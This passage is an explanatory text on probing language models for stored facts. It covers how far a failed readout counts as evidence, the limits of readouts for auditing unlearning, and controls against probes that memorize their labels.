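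$$P(\text{held} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{(1-s)\,p}{(1-s)\,p + (1-f)(1-p)}$$

Linear maps gave the same answer as OLMo 3 for 95% of athletes' sports, but the same answer as GPT-J for no more than 6% of companies' chief executives, even where GPT-J named the executive correctly. The table uses these figures as detection rates, with an assumed false alarm rate of 1% and a starting probability of 50%.

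| Detection rate | Probability after success | Probability after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (like an athlete's sport) | 99% | 5% |
| 6% (like a chief executive) | 86% | 49% |

If a readout fails to find an athlete's sport, that is strong evidence that the model doesn't hold the fact, but failing to find a company's chief executive is almost no evidence. An auditor who reports a failed readout should therefore also report how often the same readout succeeds on facts of the same kind that the model is known to hold.

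Even a high detection rate may not carry over to a model after unlearning. The training may have changed how the model stores a fact, so that a probe fitted to the original model no longer finds it. The model may also have a second path to the fact, like those that Hochman and colleagues found. Readouts are thus least suited to proving that a developer has removed a fact. The most convincing case would combine several readouts, an inspection of the weights and serious attempts to recover the fact.

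### When the probe supplies the fact

The opposite error is to credit the language model with a fact that only the probe has learned. A probe can memorize its training labels, so if they list Apple as the owner of Beats Music, it can output "Apple" even if the language model never learned this.

The basic safeguard is to keep the tested fact out of the probe's training data, a requirement that Gekhman and colleagues build into their definition of knowledge. This isn't always enough, because a probe can learn general patterns, such as which names sound Polish or which products tend to belong to Apple. It may then give the right answer about a new entity without reading any fact from the vector.

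Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text can show how much of the probe's success comes from wording. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether a model had taken an answer from its weights or from the prompt, using different Wikipedia articles for training and testing. Their best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so wording explains part of the probes' success but far from all of it.

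The ideal control is a model that never encountered the fact. If a probe trained the same way on that model also finds "Apple", the answer comes from the probe. Guo and colleagues consider it too expensive to train such a model for facts learned in pretraining. For invented facts added by fine-tuning, the model from before fine-tuning already provides this control.
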